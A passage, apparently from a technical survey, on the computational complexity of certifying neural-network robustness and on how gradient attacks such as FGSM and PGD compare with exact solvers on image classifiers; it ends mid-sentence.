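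They also prove that reachability with several conditions on the outputs is hard even when every ReLU receives only one input. The ReLUs only force each input to be 0 or 1, and the conditions on the outputs encode the clauses. But attacking a one-hidden-layer network with such ReLUs is easy. The margin of each wrong label is a sum of functions of one input each, so the attacker can maximise it one input at a time, like the ten-term loss in an earlier section.

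Limiting the number of ReLUs does help, as the previous section explained, because a solver can then try every combination of on and off states. Some other restrictions help too. Marro and Lombardi report that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) showed that exact polynomial-time attacks exist against classifiers trained on product distributions, in which the input values are independent. They also report that, for classifiers that answer according to the sign of a degree-2 polynomial, Awasthi and colleagues (2019) give a polynomial-time algorithm that either proves the classifier robust or finds an adversarial example.

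Under the max norm, that algorithm cannot be exact at every budget unless P = NP. If |xᵢ − xⱼ| is replaced with (xᵢ − xⱼ)² in the graph example, the output at every corner stays the same and the maximum is still at a corner. The result is a degree-2 polynomial, and maximizing it solves MAX-CUT. There must therefore be some gap between the budget a fast algorithm can certify and the budget at which it is guaranteed to find an adversarial example.

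### Networks with few inputs

The number of inputs affects exact search differently from the number of ReLUs. In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of N ReLUs, each ReLU's crease is a flat surface that cuts through the box, and the output is linear in every region between creases. The maximum therefore occurs at a corner of some region, where d creases or faces of the box meet. There are at most "N + 2d choose d" such points.

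Soltanalian used this method to check noisy networks with 3 inputs and 32 ReLUs. There are 8,436 ways to choose three surfaces from the 32 creases and 6 faces, compared with about 4.3 billion lists of on and off states. The method is impractical for an MNIST image, which has 784 inputs. Even with 100 ReLUs, the number of ways to choose the surfaces has about 500 digits, while the number of state lists has 31.

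For a fixed number of inputs d, the count grows roughly as Nᵈ, which is polynomial in N. But the exponent rises with d, so with ten inputs the count is roughly N¹⁰. A much better method would take time f(d) multiplied by a fixed power of N, where f could be any function. Problems with such a method are called fixed-parameter tractable.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives evidence that verification has no fixed-parameter method. It reduces the problem of finding a clique, a group of k points in a graph that are all joined to one another, to verification. An ordinary NP-hardness proof can use networks with any number of inputs, but here the number of inputs, d, has to stay proportional to k. A fixed-parameter method for verification would then also find cliques in fixed-parameter time, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.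 Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, finding a clique takes time that grows like the size of the graph raised to a multiple of k. An exponent proportional to d is therefore about the best that an exact solver can guarantee.

Some hard questions about networks behave differently. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* cites a proof that deciding whether a one-hidden-layer network always maps different inputs to different outputs is coNP-complete but fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension.

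Certificates based on a Lipschitz constant have a similar problem, because a constant that is too high makes them too cautious. According to the same work, Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved that computing the smallest valid constant is NP-hard for a two-layer ReLU network when changes are measured by Euclidean length. The same work also gives a randomised approximation algorithm with fixed-parameter running time, so a reasonable estimate can be easier to get than the exact constant.

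### Choosing weights that make a network robust

Training a robust network adds a search for weights to the questions of attack and certification. With θ for the weights, the three problems are:

- attack: there exists x′ in the box such that the network changes its answer
- certification: for all x′ in the box, the network keeps its answer
- robust training: there exists θ such that, for all x′ in the box, the network keeps its answer.

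The formula (X or Y) and (not X or not Y) shows the effect of the extra "for all". It is true when exactly one of the variables is true, so it is easy to satisfy if we choose both. But if we choose X first and an opponent then chooses Y, the opponent can always make the formula false by copying our choice. In robust training, the weights correspond to X and the attacker's input corresponds to Y.

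Marro and Lombardi prove that robust training is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for a single input. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an NP search could solve if it could also get the answer to any NP question in one step. Checking a proposed attack takes one run of the network, but checking proposed weights for robust training means certifying the network, which is itself coNP-complete. Their proof starts from a logical formula with two groups of variables, encodes the first group in the weights and leaves the second as inputs. Most complexity theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than NP. If so, even a machine that solved every NP problem instantly could not train robustly in polynomial time in the worst case.

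The theorem depends on a restriction that ordinary training does not have. If the final layer's weights are free, setting them all to zero makes the network give the same answer everywhere, so it is robust at every input. Adding the right constant to the output also makes that answer correct for one chosen input. Marro and Lombardi avoid this with a rule for which weights are valid, and the hardness comes from the valid ones. (They print the condition as "if the weights are valid, the network is robust", but it has to be "the weights are valid and the network is robust", since otherwise any invalid weights would count as a solution.) In practice, a network must classify many images correctly, which rules out the constant network, but the theorem does not show that this requirement alone makes training Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

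The search for a backdoor has the same structure. A backdoor trigger is a small patch that makes a network give a chosen label to every image that carries it, so finding one means deciding whether some patch works for all images. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that this decision problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when each patch value must come from a finite list. Therefore, no method that makes polynomially many calls to an exact robustness solver can decide the problem in general, unless Σ₂ᵖ collapses to a lower class.

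The proof fails when patch values can be any real number, because a value of ½ makes both a variable and its negation false, which no truth assignment can do. Whether the continuous problem is equally hard is an open question.

### Uncertain weights

Stored weights can also change after training, for example through memory faults or variation in analog hardware. Wurm asks whether an unsafe output is possible if each weight can lie anywhere in its own small interval. This problem is ∃ℝ-complete, which means it is computationally equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class ∃ℝ contains NP, and researchers generally expect it to be larger.

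This result does not require ReLUs. If every unit passes on its weighted sum and the weights are fixed, the output is linear in the input, and linear programming solves the problem quickly. If the weights are also unknown, the network multiplies one unknown by another. Wurm's proof needs only one input, fixed at 1. A connection with weight a carries the value a to a unit, and a second connection multiplies it by another weight, q. Requiring the result to be 1 gives the equation aq = 1. The proof combines such equations with sums to encode an ∃ℝ-complete problem.

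The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even when the intervals shrink like any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. The opposite question, whether a ReLU network is safe for every permitted choice of weights and inputs, is complete for ∀ℝ, the matching "for all" class. Exact solvers that use linear conditions and on-off variables therefore cannot handle uncertain weights just by adding the weights as variables.

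The proof needs some stored weights to appear on two connections, as in convolutional layers. Wurm leaves open the cases where each weight appears only once or where only one weight is uncertain. The paper dates from 25 September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Wurm discloses that a language model helped draft arguments and says he checked every proof.

### What the theorems imply for trained networks

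All these proofs rely on networks designed to be hard, and a class of networks can contain hard cases while most of its members are easy. For example, if the graph used to build the network above has no loop with an odd number of edges, a simple procedure finds a split that cuts every edge, so the maximum is the number of edges. This easy case has the same architecture and weight values as the hard cases and differs only in its pattern of connections.

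Experiments by Weng and colleagues also suggest that trained networks can be easier than the worst case. Besides proving their theorem, they built fast methods for certifying a radius. On small networks, these methods certified radii within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact distances and ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver. These results are consistent with the theorem, which only rules out a guarantee that holds for every network. The theorem therefore cannot be used to predict how far off a bound will be on a particular trained network.

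Marro and Lombardi reply that their proofs depend on two general properties. Neural networks can represent input-output relations at least as complex as Boolean formulas, and robustness is a claim about every input in a region. They note that problems of the "exists, for all" kind are much harder for logic solvers in practice than plain satisfiability problems. They also argue that this difference in difficulty helps explain why attackers have broken so many published defences.

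The first property shows that hard networks exist, but not that training tends to produce them. The record of broken defences is also weak evidence, because it has simpler explanations. Marro and Lombardi themselves note that an attacker can study a finished defence and concentrate on one input at a time, while the defender has to protect many inputs in advance. Sälzer and Lange make a more limited claim. They think it unlikely that anyone will find a practically useful class of networks for which exact search is always fast, because very simple structures and weights are enough for hardness. That is plausible for classes defined by layers or weight values, but a class could also be defined by how training arranges the weights.

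Soltanalian's result suggests that the hardness does not depend on exact coincidences among a network's weights, which the randomness of training would destroy. He adds independent random noise to every weight and constant of a hard network. The original values lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1/2048, or about 0.0005. He proves that no exact solver can have a polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of every network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly with only a small chance of error.

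The proof works because the gap between "yes" and "no" grows with the number of clauses, m. The highest output is at least m/60, or about 0.017m, above or below the threshold, while the noise moves the output by at most about 0.009m on average, wherever the input is in the box. For large m, the total shift is very unlikely to be far from its average, and the probability that the noise makes the answer wrong is at most e^(−m/8).

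This rules out exact coincidences as the general source of hardness, but only for very small noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0009, the bound on the average shift is as large as the gap, and the argument fails. The theorem also lets an adversary choose the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

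## Gradient attacks compared with exact solvers

To measure how far an attack falls short, a tester needs to know the true worst case. Exact solvers can find it, but mostly for small networks or for networks whose training made them easy to solve. A solver could fix each of the k unstable ReLUs as on or off and solve one linear program for each of the 2ᵏ combinations. Practical solvers save work by ruling out large groups of combinations at once.

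### One on-off variable for each unstable ReLU

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Suppose the input z of a ReLU stays between l and u everywhere in the box, and let y be its output. A stable ReLU is already linear. Only an unstable ReLU, with l below 0 and u above it, needs an extra variable a, which is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". Four conditions then link a, z and y:

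- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

For a ReLU with inputs in [−1, 2], the last two conditions become y ≤ 2a and y ≤ z + 1 − a. If a is 0, then y must be 0, and because y ≥ z, the input can be at most 0. If a is 1, then y must equal z, and because y ≥ 0, the input must be at least 0. The conditions therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly.

The problem is hard because a must be a whole number. If a may take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, but z no longer determines y. At z = 0, for example, a = ⅓ allows y to be as high as ⅔. The upper limit on y is now the line y = ⅔(z + 1), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph.

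| Input z | True output | Highest output after relaxing a |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every true combination of inputs and outputs still satisfies the relaxed conditions, so the relaxed maximum is an upper bound on the true one.

The relaxation is more accurate when the range of z is narrow. If the bounds on z were −4 and 4, the relaxed output at z = 0 could reach 2. Tjeng and colleagues therefore bound every unit before the main search. They start with interval arithmetic, which adds up the most extreme contributions from the previous layer. This is quick and gives exact ranges in the first layer, but the ranges become too wide in deeper layers. When these ranges don't determine whether a ReLU is active, they compute a tighter range with a linear program.

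### Branching and discarding

Sometimes the relaxed problem gives the answer immediately. In the two-input network from the first section, with ε = 0.1, bounding the two ReLUs separately gave an upper bound of 0.2 on the margin, which was too high to certify the network. The relaxed linear program links both ReLUs to the same difference, x₁ − x₂, and gives a maximum margin of −0.1. This is the true maximum, so the solver can certify the network without trying any combination of ReLU states.

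If the relaxed maximum is too high, the solver uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem in two, with the ReLU on in one part and off in the other. Fixing one ReLU often narrows the ranges of others, which lowers the upper bounds. The solver discards a part if its conditions contradict each other or if its upper bound is too low to matter, and it splits the remaining parts again.

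The unsatisfiable eight-clause formula from the section on NP-hardness is a small example. Its network has three inputs and 14 ReLUs, so there are 16,384 combinations of on/off states. The formula would be satisfiable if the output F could reach 1.5. The table shows the steps of a solver that splits on whether an input is above or below ½. Each split fixes the states of both ReLUs that measure that input's distance from ½.

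| Parts of the box | Highest relaxed output in each part | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 1.5 | Split on x₁ |
| 2 halves | 1.5 | Split on x₂ |
| 4 quarters | 1.0 | Discard all four |

Solving seven linear programs therefore proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. The first one does not help, because relaxing the ReLUs allows an output of 1.5 at the centre of the box, where the true output is 0. Finding the exact maximum, 0.5, would also require splitting on x₃, for a total of 15 linear programs. On larger formulas the number of parts can grow exponentially, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

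### Adversarial examples that PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues ran their solver on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with a limit of 20 minutes per image. On some networks it finished every test image, which gave the exact adversarial error.

Four of these networks share an architecture with two convolutional layers and 4,804 ReLUs. Each was trained for a different budget using certified training, which lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The table compares the share of MNIST test images for which PGD found an adversarial example with the share for which one exists.

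| Budget ε | Error on unchanged images | Error found by PGD | True adversarial error | Share of vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column can be calculated from the other figures. It leaves out images that the network gets wrong without any change, since these require no attack. At ε = 0.1, an attack could turn 249 of the 10,000 test images from correct classifications into errors, and PGD missed 27 of them. At ε = 0.4, it missed 976 of 2,285.

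The larger box may not be the only cause of the misses, because each row also uses a different network. PGD did about as well on a small fully connected network trained against PGD. At ε = 0.1, it found errors on 9.03% of the images, compared with a true figure of 9.74%.

To see what PGD missed, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by their exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. PGD nearly always succeeded when this distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. They expected this pattern. If the nearest adversarial example is close, such examples tend to fill more of the box, so more starting points lead to one. If its distance is just under ε, the vulnerable region may be a small corner that few searches reach.

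Judging a defence by PGD alone could be misleading. Tjeng and colleagues point out that training could push the nearest adversarial examples to just inside the perturbation budget, so that the network looks robust to PGD but is still vulnerable. They ran PGD from a single random start for each image, so restarts would probably find some of the examples it missed. They did not test FGSM.

### Why some networks take longer to solve

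The number of unstable ReLUs predicts solving time better than the total number. These are averages for MNIST networks at ε = 0.1.

| Network and training | Total ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Same architecture, PGD training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
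| Two hidden layers, PGD training | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |
| One hidden layer, certified training with a semidefinite relaxation | 500 | 298 | 312 |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one takes almost 40 times as long as the other. The network with 500 ReLUs takes nearly seven times as long as the one with 48,064.

The number of unstable ReLUs does not fully explain how long the solver takes. A CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs had about 1,900 unstable ones, yet the solver took only 15 seconds per image at a budget of 8 colour levels. It could rule out about seven of the ten labels from the bounds alone, but none for the 500-ReLU network. The CIFAR-10 network also misclassified 73% of the unchanged images, and the solver does not need to search for attacks on those.

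When the solver runs out of time, the exact error remains unknown. The adversarial error is between 4.21% and 7.21% for the PGD-trained convolutional network and between 14.36% and 30.81% for the 500-ReLU network. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of that network's first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero. The error on unchanged images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the range for the adversarial error narrowed to between 15.03% and 18.26%. Much of the original uncertainty therefore probably came from unfinished searches rather than vulnerable images.

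An exact solver that stops early can find fewer adversarial examples than PGD. Using GLPK, a free program for mixed-integer problems, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for only 3.50% of the images on the first network in the table, while PGD found them for 4.11%. Gurobi, the commercial program they used for their main results, found all 4.38%.

### How far FGSM overshoots the nearest adversarial example

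Marro and Lombardi compared FGSM itself with exact answers. In addition to proving complexity results, they built UG100, a collection of adversarial examples for 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. The examples come from heuristic attacks and from the solver of Tjeng and colleagues. For each dataset, they trained each of three small architectures in three ways: ordinary training, PGD training, and PGD training with extra steps that make ReLUs stable and remove weights.

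They measured the max-norm distance to the nearest adversarial example. For FGSM, they tried many values of ε and kept the smallest one that worked. This removes much of the harm from overshooting, so the result mainly reflects the quality of the sign direction.

| Attack | Mean excess distance, MNIST | Mean excess distance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |
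| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Best of seven attacks | 4.1% | 2.2% |

DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the point where the label would change according to a linear estimate. The seven attacks in the last row are the four above it and three other multi-step attacks. With faster settings, the best of the seven gave 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10.

An excess of 44% means that FGSM had to move, on average, 1.44 times as far as the nearest adversarial example. Roughly, with a fixed budget of ε = 0.1, FGSM would typically succeed only if the nearest adversarial example were within about 0.07, while PGD would succeed up to about 0.09. The excess for FGSM varied across the nine MNIST networks with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so individual networks can differ a lot from these estimates.

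The percentages can also exaggerate small differences. The FGSM distance was within one colour level of the exact distance for 69% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with only 28% of the MNIST images. But when Marro and Lombardi removed FGSM from the pool, the average excess stayed the same to two decimal places on both datasets.

The pool of attacks did worse on PGD-trained networks than on ordinary ones for all six architectures. In the largest case, its excess rose from 4.5% to 8.8%. Attack results can therefore make a defence look slightly better than it is, even when a tester combines several attacks.

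The averages may also be too favourable to the attacks. Marro and Lombardi left out images for which the solver had not proved its answer optimal. These made up on average 12% of the images for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. If they are also harder to attack, the true excess is larger. The experiment took about 45,000 hours of processor-core time, even though the networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters.

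Marro and Lombardi argue that a consistent overestimate is almost as useful as an exact answer, because a tester can correct for it. They fitted straight lines that predict the exact distance from the attack distance. With the strong settings, the lines for the pool of attacks explained over 99% of the variation on average. FGSM alone was less accurate and also less predictable, and its lines explained 76% of the variation on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10.

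They also fitted cautious lines that should exceed the true distance for only 1% of images. On images held out from the fit, the rate was between 0.9% and 1.3% in 35 of 36 tests and 4.1% in the other. The lines are well calibrated, but they give a statistical estimate, not a certificate for any single image. Fitting them also requires exact distances from the same network, which a tester cannot get when the network is too large for an exact solver.

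### The gap left by cheaper upper bounds

A certification method can run much faster by skipping branching and using only the relaxed problem. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tests how much accuracy this loses for methods that relax each layer separately, as in the ReLU example above, where the relaxed outputs lie between the ReLU and the straight line joining its ends.

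Many such methods also solve the relaxed problem only approximately, so their bounds might be loose because of the relaxation itself or because of the approximate solution. To separate these effects, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best possible relaxation of this kind exactly. The resulting bounds were only slightly better than those from an existing fast method. They also proved that switching to the dual problem, a standard way to compute such bounds, cannot give a better result than the best layer-by-layer relaxation, a limit they call a barrier.

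On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks tested, PGD consistently found adversarial examples at 1.5 to 5 times the distance the relaxation could certify. If the relaxation certifies a distance of 0.02, for instance, the nearest adversarial example PGD finds may be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.10 away. The true distance to the nearest adversarial example lies between the certified distance and the one PGD finds, but the ratio does not show which is closer to it.

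Exact solutions suggest that the relaxation is usually less accurate than the attack. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified max-norm distance was less than half the true one. In UG100, PGD overestimated the distance by only 11% to 19% on average. The two results come from different networks, so we cannot simply multiply the errors to explain the range from 1.5 to 5, but an attack error of 19% would account for only a small part of a fivefold gap.

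Branching can get past the barrier because each relaxation then covers fewer cases. Relaxing several ReLUs together can too, since the barrier applies only to methods that treat each layer separately.

### What current solvers can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares solvers every year on standard hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems.

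The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a faster kind of relaxation that runs well on graphics processors. It puts one straight line above each unstable ReLU and one below it, then works back through the layers to get a single linear bound on the output in terms of the inputs. This bound is highest at a corner of the box, which the solver finds with the same sign rule as FGSM. Unlike the estimate FGSM uses, which may be too low, the bound is never below the true output.

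For inputs in [−1, 2], the upper line is again ⅔(z + 1), and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line. The solver adjusts these slopes α by gradient steps to tighten the final bound. It then branches on unstable ReLUs and adds the conditions from each split to the same calculation. For smaller networks it can also use a mixed-integer program.

The competition's networks vary widely in size.

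| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can change | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 20 minutes on average |

Solvers may be unable to certify a network at useful budgets even if it appears in the competition. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, which can leave most ReLUs stable even in a very large network. The vision transformers are unusually shallow and narrow, and their budget is a single colour level.

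The share of competition problems that a tool solves is also a poor guide to how it would perform on ordinary images, because some teams that propose benchmarks select problems for their difficulty. The team that proposed the vision-transformer benchmark removed images that a simple bound could certify and images on which PGD could fool the network with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, leaving only those that neither method could settle.

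One 2026 benchmark includes results for whole test sets. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds on 10,000 images for each of six networks, all with certified training. The solver decided 57,006 of the 60,000 cases and ran out of time on the other 2,994, or 5%. Many of the decided cases were easy because the networks misclassify the unchanged images, and excluding these raises the share of timeouts to about 8%.

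The timeouts can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2 colour levels, the solver certified 66.0% of images for one network and 60.3% for a wider version. It timed out on 6.6% and 14.3% respectively, so the true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.6% for the first network and 74.6% for the second.

Other benchmarks test the solvers themselves. One rewrites existing networks so that stable ReLUs become unstable, while every input still produces the same output. This makes the networks harder to verify without changing their robustness. Another uses networks built from random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much like the networks in the NP-hardness proofs. A third contains planted adversarial examples that PGD has difficulty finding, which can expose a solver that wrongly certifies a network.

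Rounding also limits how exact these solvers are. Many assume real-number arithmetic, while the network itself runs with limited precision, so their results can differ for an input very close to the point where the label changes. For 2026 the organisers required every reported adversarial example to lie strictly inside the permitted box. They still gave full points if the network's output missed the required condition by at most 0.0001, but they did not treat such an example as proof that another tool's certificate was wrong.

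### From small networks to large ones

The networks with exact answers are not a random sample, since many are small and many of the larger ones were trained in a way that kept most of their ReLUs stable. This stability may hold only within the perturbation budget used in training. In one network that Tjeng and colleagues studied, which had certified training at ε = 0.1, the number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply once the budget passed 0.102. An ordinary network of the same size can have many more unstable ReLUs, which makes exact search slower and can also make FGSM more likely to miss the worst-case input.

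The measurements do not show whether attacks do better or worse as networks grow. The pooled attacks came closer to the exact distance on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, although CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values, but PGD alone did worse on CIFAR-10. The networks, training budgets and attack settings also differed between the datasets, so neither result can be extrapolated to a large image classifier.

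The UG100 networks also classified at most 56% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and a more accurate network may have a loss surface of a different shape. The exact studies measured wrong labels and distances rather than the highest loss in the box. Even when a network gives the right label everywhere in the box, FGSM can fall far short of the maximum loss there, and these results would not show that shortfall.

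When exact solvers can't handle a network, a tester can still compare FGSM with stronger attacks such as PGD. If PGD reaches a higher loss, the difference is a lower bound on how far FGSM fell short of the maximum loss.

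## Attack experiments on networks too large to solve exactly

Researchers who compare attacks on large networks usually report accuracy under attack, the share of test images the network still labels correctly after the attack has changed them. This is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so of two attacks with the same budget, the one that leaves the lower accuracy gives the closer estimate.

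### The error rates of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in 2014 and tested it on undefended networks. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier (logistic regression for more than two labels) misclassified 99.9% of the changed images, and a maxout network misclassified 89.4%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%. The CIFAR-10 ε applies to rescaled images whose pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5.

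The one-step attack's error rates show that the networks were fragile. No attack could have raised the softmax classifier's error by more than another 0.1 percentage points, so one step was enough. A stronger attack could have raised the error of either maxout network by at most 12.85 points. The difference between one-step and many-step attacks was much clearer on larger images.

### One step against several on ImageNet

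In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked Inception v3, which labels about 78% of unchanged ImageNet images correctly. FGSM produced error rates of 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 colour levels. Their strongest attack produced errors on more than 99% of images.

The strongest attack differs from FGSM by taking many steps of one colour level each and by moving towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, instead of away from the correct label. The table shows the network's accuracy under three attacks that make one or both of these changes.

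| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely label | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Small steps away from the right label | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Small steps towards the least likely label | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Neither change has much effect alone, but together they fool the network almost every time. The number of small steps grows with the budget, from two or three at ε = 2 to 20 at ε = 16. This may be why the attacks differ less at the smallest budget.

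The one-step attack also gets worse as its budget grows. Accuracy under the attack rises from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16, although the true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. The difference is about 1,150 of the 50,000 test images, too many to be chance. The attack probably overshoots inputs that would have fooled the network.

### Transfer between networks

One-step examples did better than iterative ones when Kurakin and colleagues made them on one network and tested them on another. They used two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third version with a different activation function, and Inception v4. The table shows their results at ε = 16, averaged over the four networks when examples were made and tested on the same network, and over the twelve ordered pairs when the networks differed.

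| Attack | Error on the attacked network | Error on a different network | Share of successful examples that fool a different network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 51% | 54% |
| Small steps away from the right label | 76% | 46% | 39% |
| Small steps towards the least likely label | 99–100% | 31% | 12% |

The last column exaggerates the advantage of FGSM because it counts only examples that fooled the attacked network. FGSM fools that network on fewer images, which are probably the easier ones. In the middle column, which counts every image, FGSM leads the second attack by only 5 points. Its lead is 9 points if an error counts only when the right label is not among the network's five highest scores. These networks also misclassify about 22% of unchanged images, so the strongest attack adds only about 9 points of error on a different network.

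Kurakin and colleagues suggest that multi-step attacks overfit to the exact weights of the attacked network, but did not test this explanation. All four networks belong to the same family, so the figures may not carry over to less similar networks. The first column applies to an attacker who has the network's own gradients, and FGSM ranks last in it.

### A hundred thousand restarts

Multi-step attacks could also be far from the worst case. Mądry and colleagues looked for signs of this by running PGD on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, starting from 100,000 random points in the box around each image and continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range with no outliers, for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks.

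The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box, and the changes that led to these end points were nearly at right angles to one another. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle, so the end points were separate peaks. Some of the changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which FGSM uses to choose its direction.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find significantly better peaks than PGD. If they are right, a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that the experiment does not rule out isolated peaks with a much higher loss.

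If a share p of the starting points leads PGD to a higher peak, all 100,000 restarts miss it with probability (1 − p)^100,000. This is below 5% only if p is more than about 1 in 33,000. The experiment is therefore good evidence that PGD can't reach a higher peak from a larger share of the box than this, but it doesn't limit how high the peaks reached from a smaller share could be.

Similar final losses can even be a sign that every run has missed the maximum by a wide margin. An earlier section used the invented loss 0.2δ + 2·ReLU(−δ − 0.5), which has a peak of 0.2 at one end of δ's range and 0.8 at the other. Adding up 784 copies of it, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, gives a total loss with a maximum of 627. A search with small steps from a random start finds the higher peak in about a quarter of the copies, so the total it reaches averages 274, with a standard deviation of about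 7. The best of 100,000 runs reaches about 306.

The runs agree because each total adds up hundreds of independent results, whose differences largely cancel. This example shows only that runs can agree without having found the maximum. It does not suggest that PGD misses half of the maximum in practice, because a real network's loss is not a sum of separate terms.

The same work also measured how accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger. These are the results for the two PGD-trained networks.

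| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 colour levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 7 steps (CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps (MNIST) or 20 steps (CIFAR-10) | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

FGSM found about a third of the errors that the strongest attack found on MNIST and about three quarters of those it found on CIFAR-10. Restarts lowered the MNIST accuracy by another 2.5 points, so one run can change the label when another doesn't, even if their final losses are similar.

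### Later attacks on the same two networks

Croce and Hein (2020) later tested the conjecture on the same networks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, comparing PGD with Auto-PGD (APGD), a version that adjusts its own step size. They gave PGD a momentum term, which carries over part of the previous step, and tried seven step sizes with 1,000 steps each. Every setting levelled off at a lower average loss than APGD reached. PGD therefore missed some higher-loss inputs that a gradient method could find.

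The effect on accuracy was small. A combination of four attacks lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from the published 47.04% to 44.04%, and APGD alone lowered it to 44.75%. The MNIST network's accuracy fell from 89.62% to 88.50%. Most of that drop came from Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, which lowered accuracy to 88.56%. APGD ran without restarts on MNIST and lowered accuracy only to 90.57%.

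Brendel, Rauber and colleagues found a larger gap with another gradient method in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019). Their attack starts from an image that already has a different label and follows the boundary between the labels towards the original image. At ε = 0.33, it lowered the MNIST network's accuracy to 49.1%, compared with 60.1% for PGD, even though the researchers had tuned the settings of both attacks. On the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.03, the two attacks lowered accuracy to 57.0% and 57.1%.

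The conjecture therefore holds up fairly well for the CIFAR-10 network but not for the MNIST one. An important qualification to the 11-point gap is that the MNIST network was trained only for budgets up to 0.3. Mądry and colleagues had reported that its accuracy drops sharply just above that budget, where an attack that finds slightly closer adversarial examples can change the labels of many images. As the previous section described, exact solvers also show that PGD can miss many vulnerable images on small MNIST networks.

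### Gradient masking

An attack can fall much further short when the gradients are unreliable. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as resisting attackers who know the whole network, but none came with a certificate. Seven relied on gradient masking. Attacks designed to work without reliable gradients reduced accuracy to 9% or less for six of the seven and to 55% for the other.

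Athalye and colleagues describe three mechanisms:

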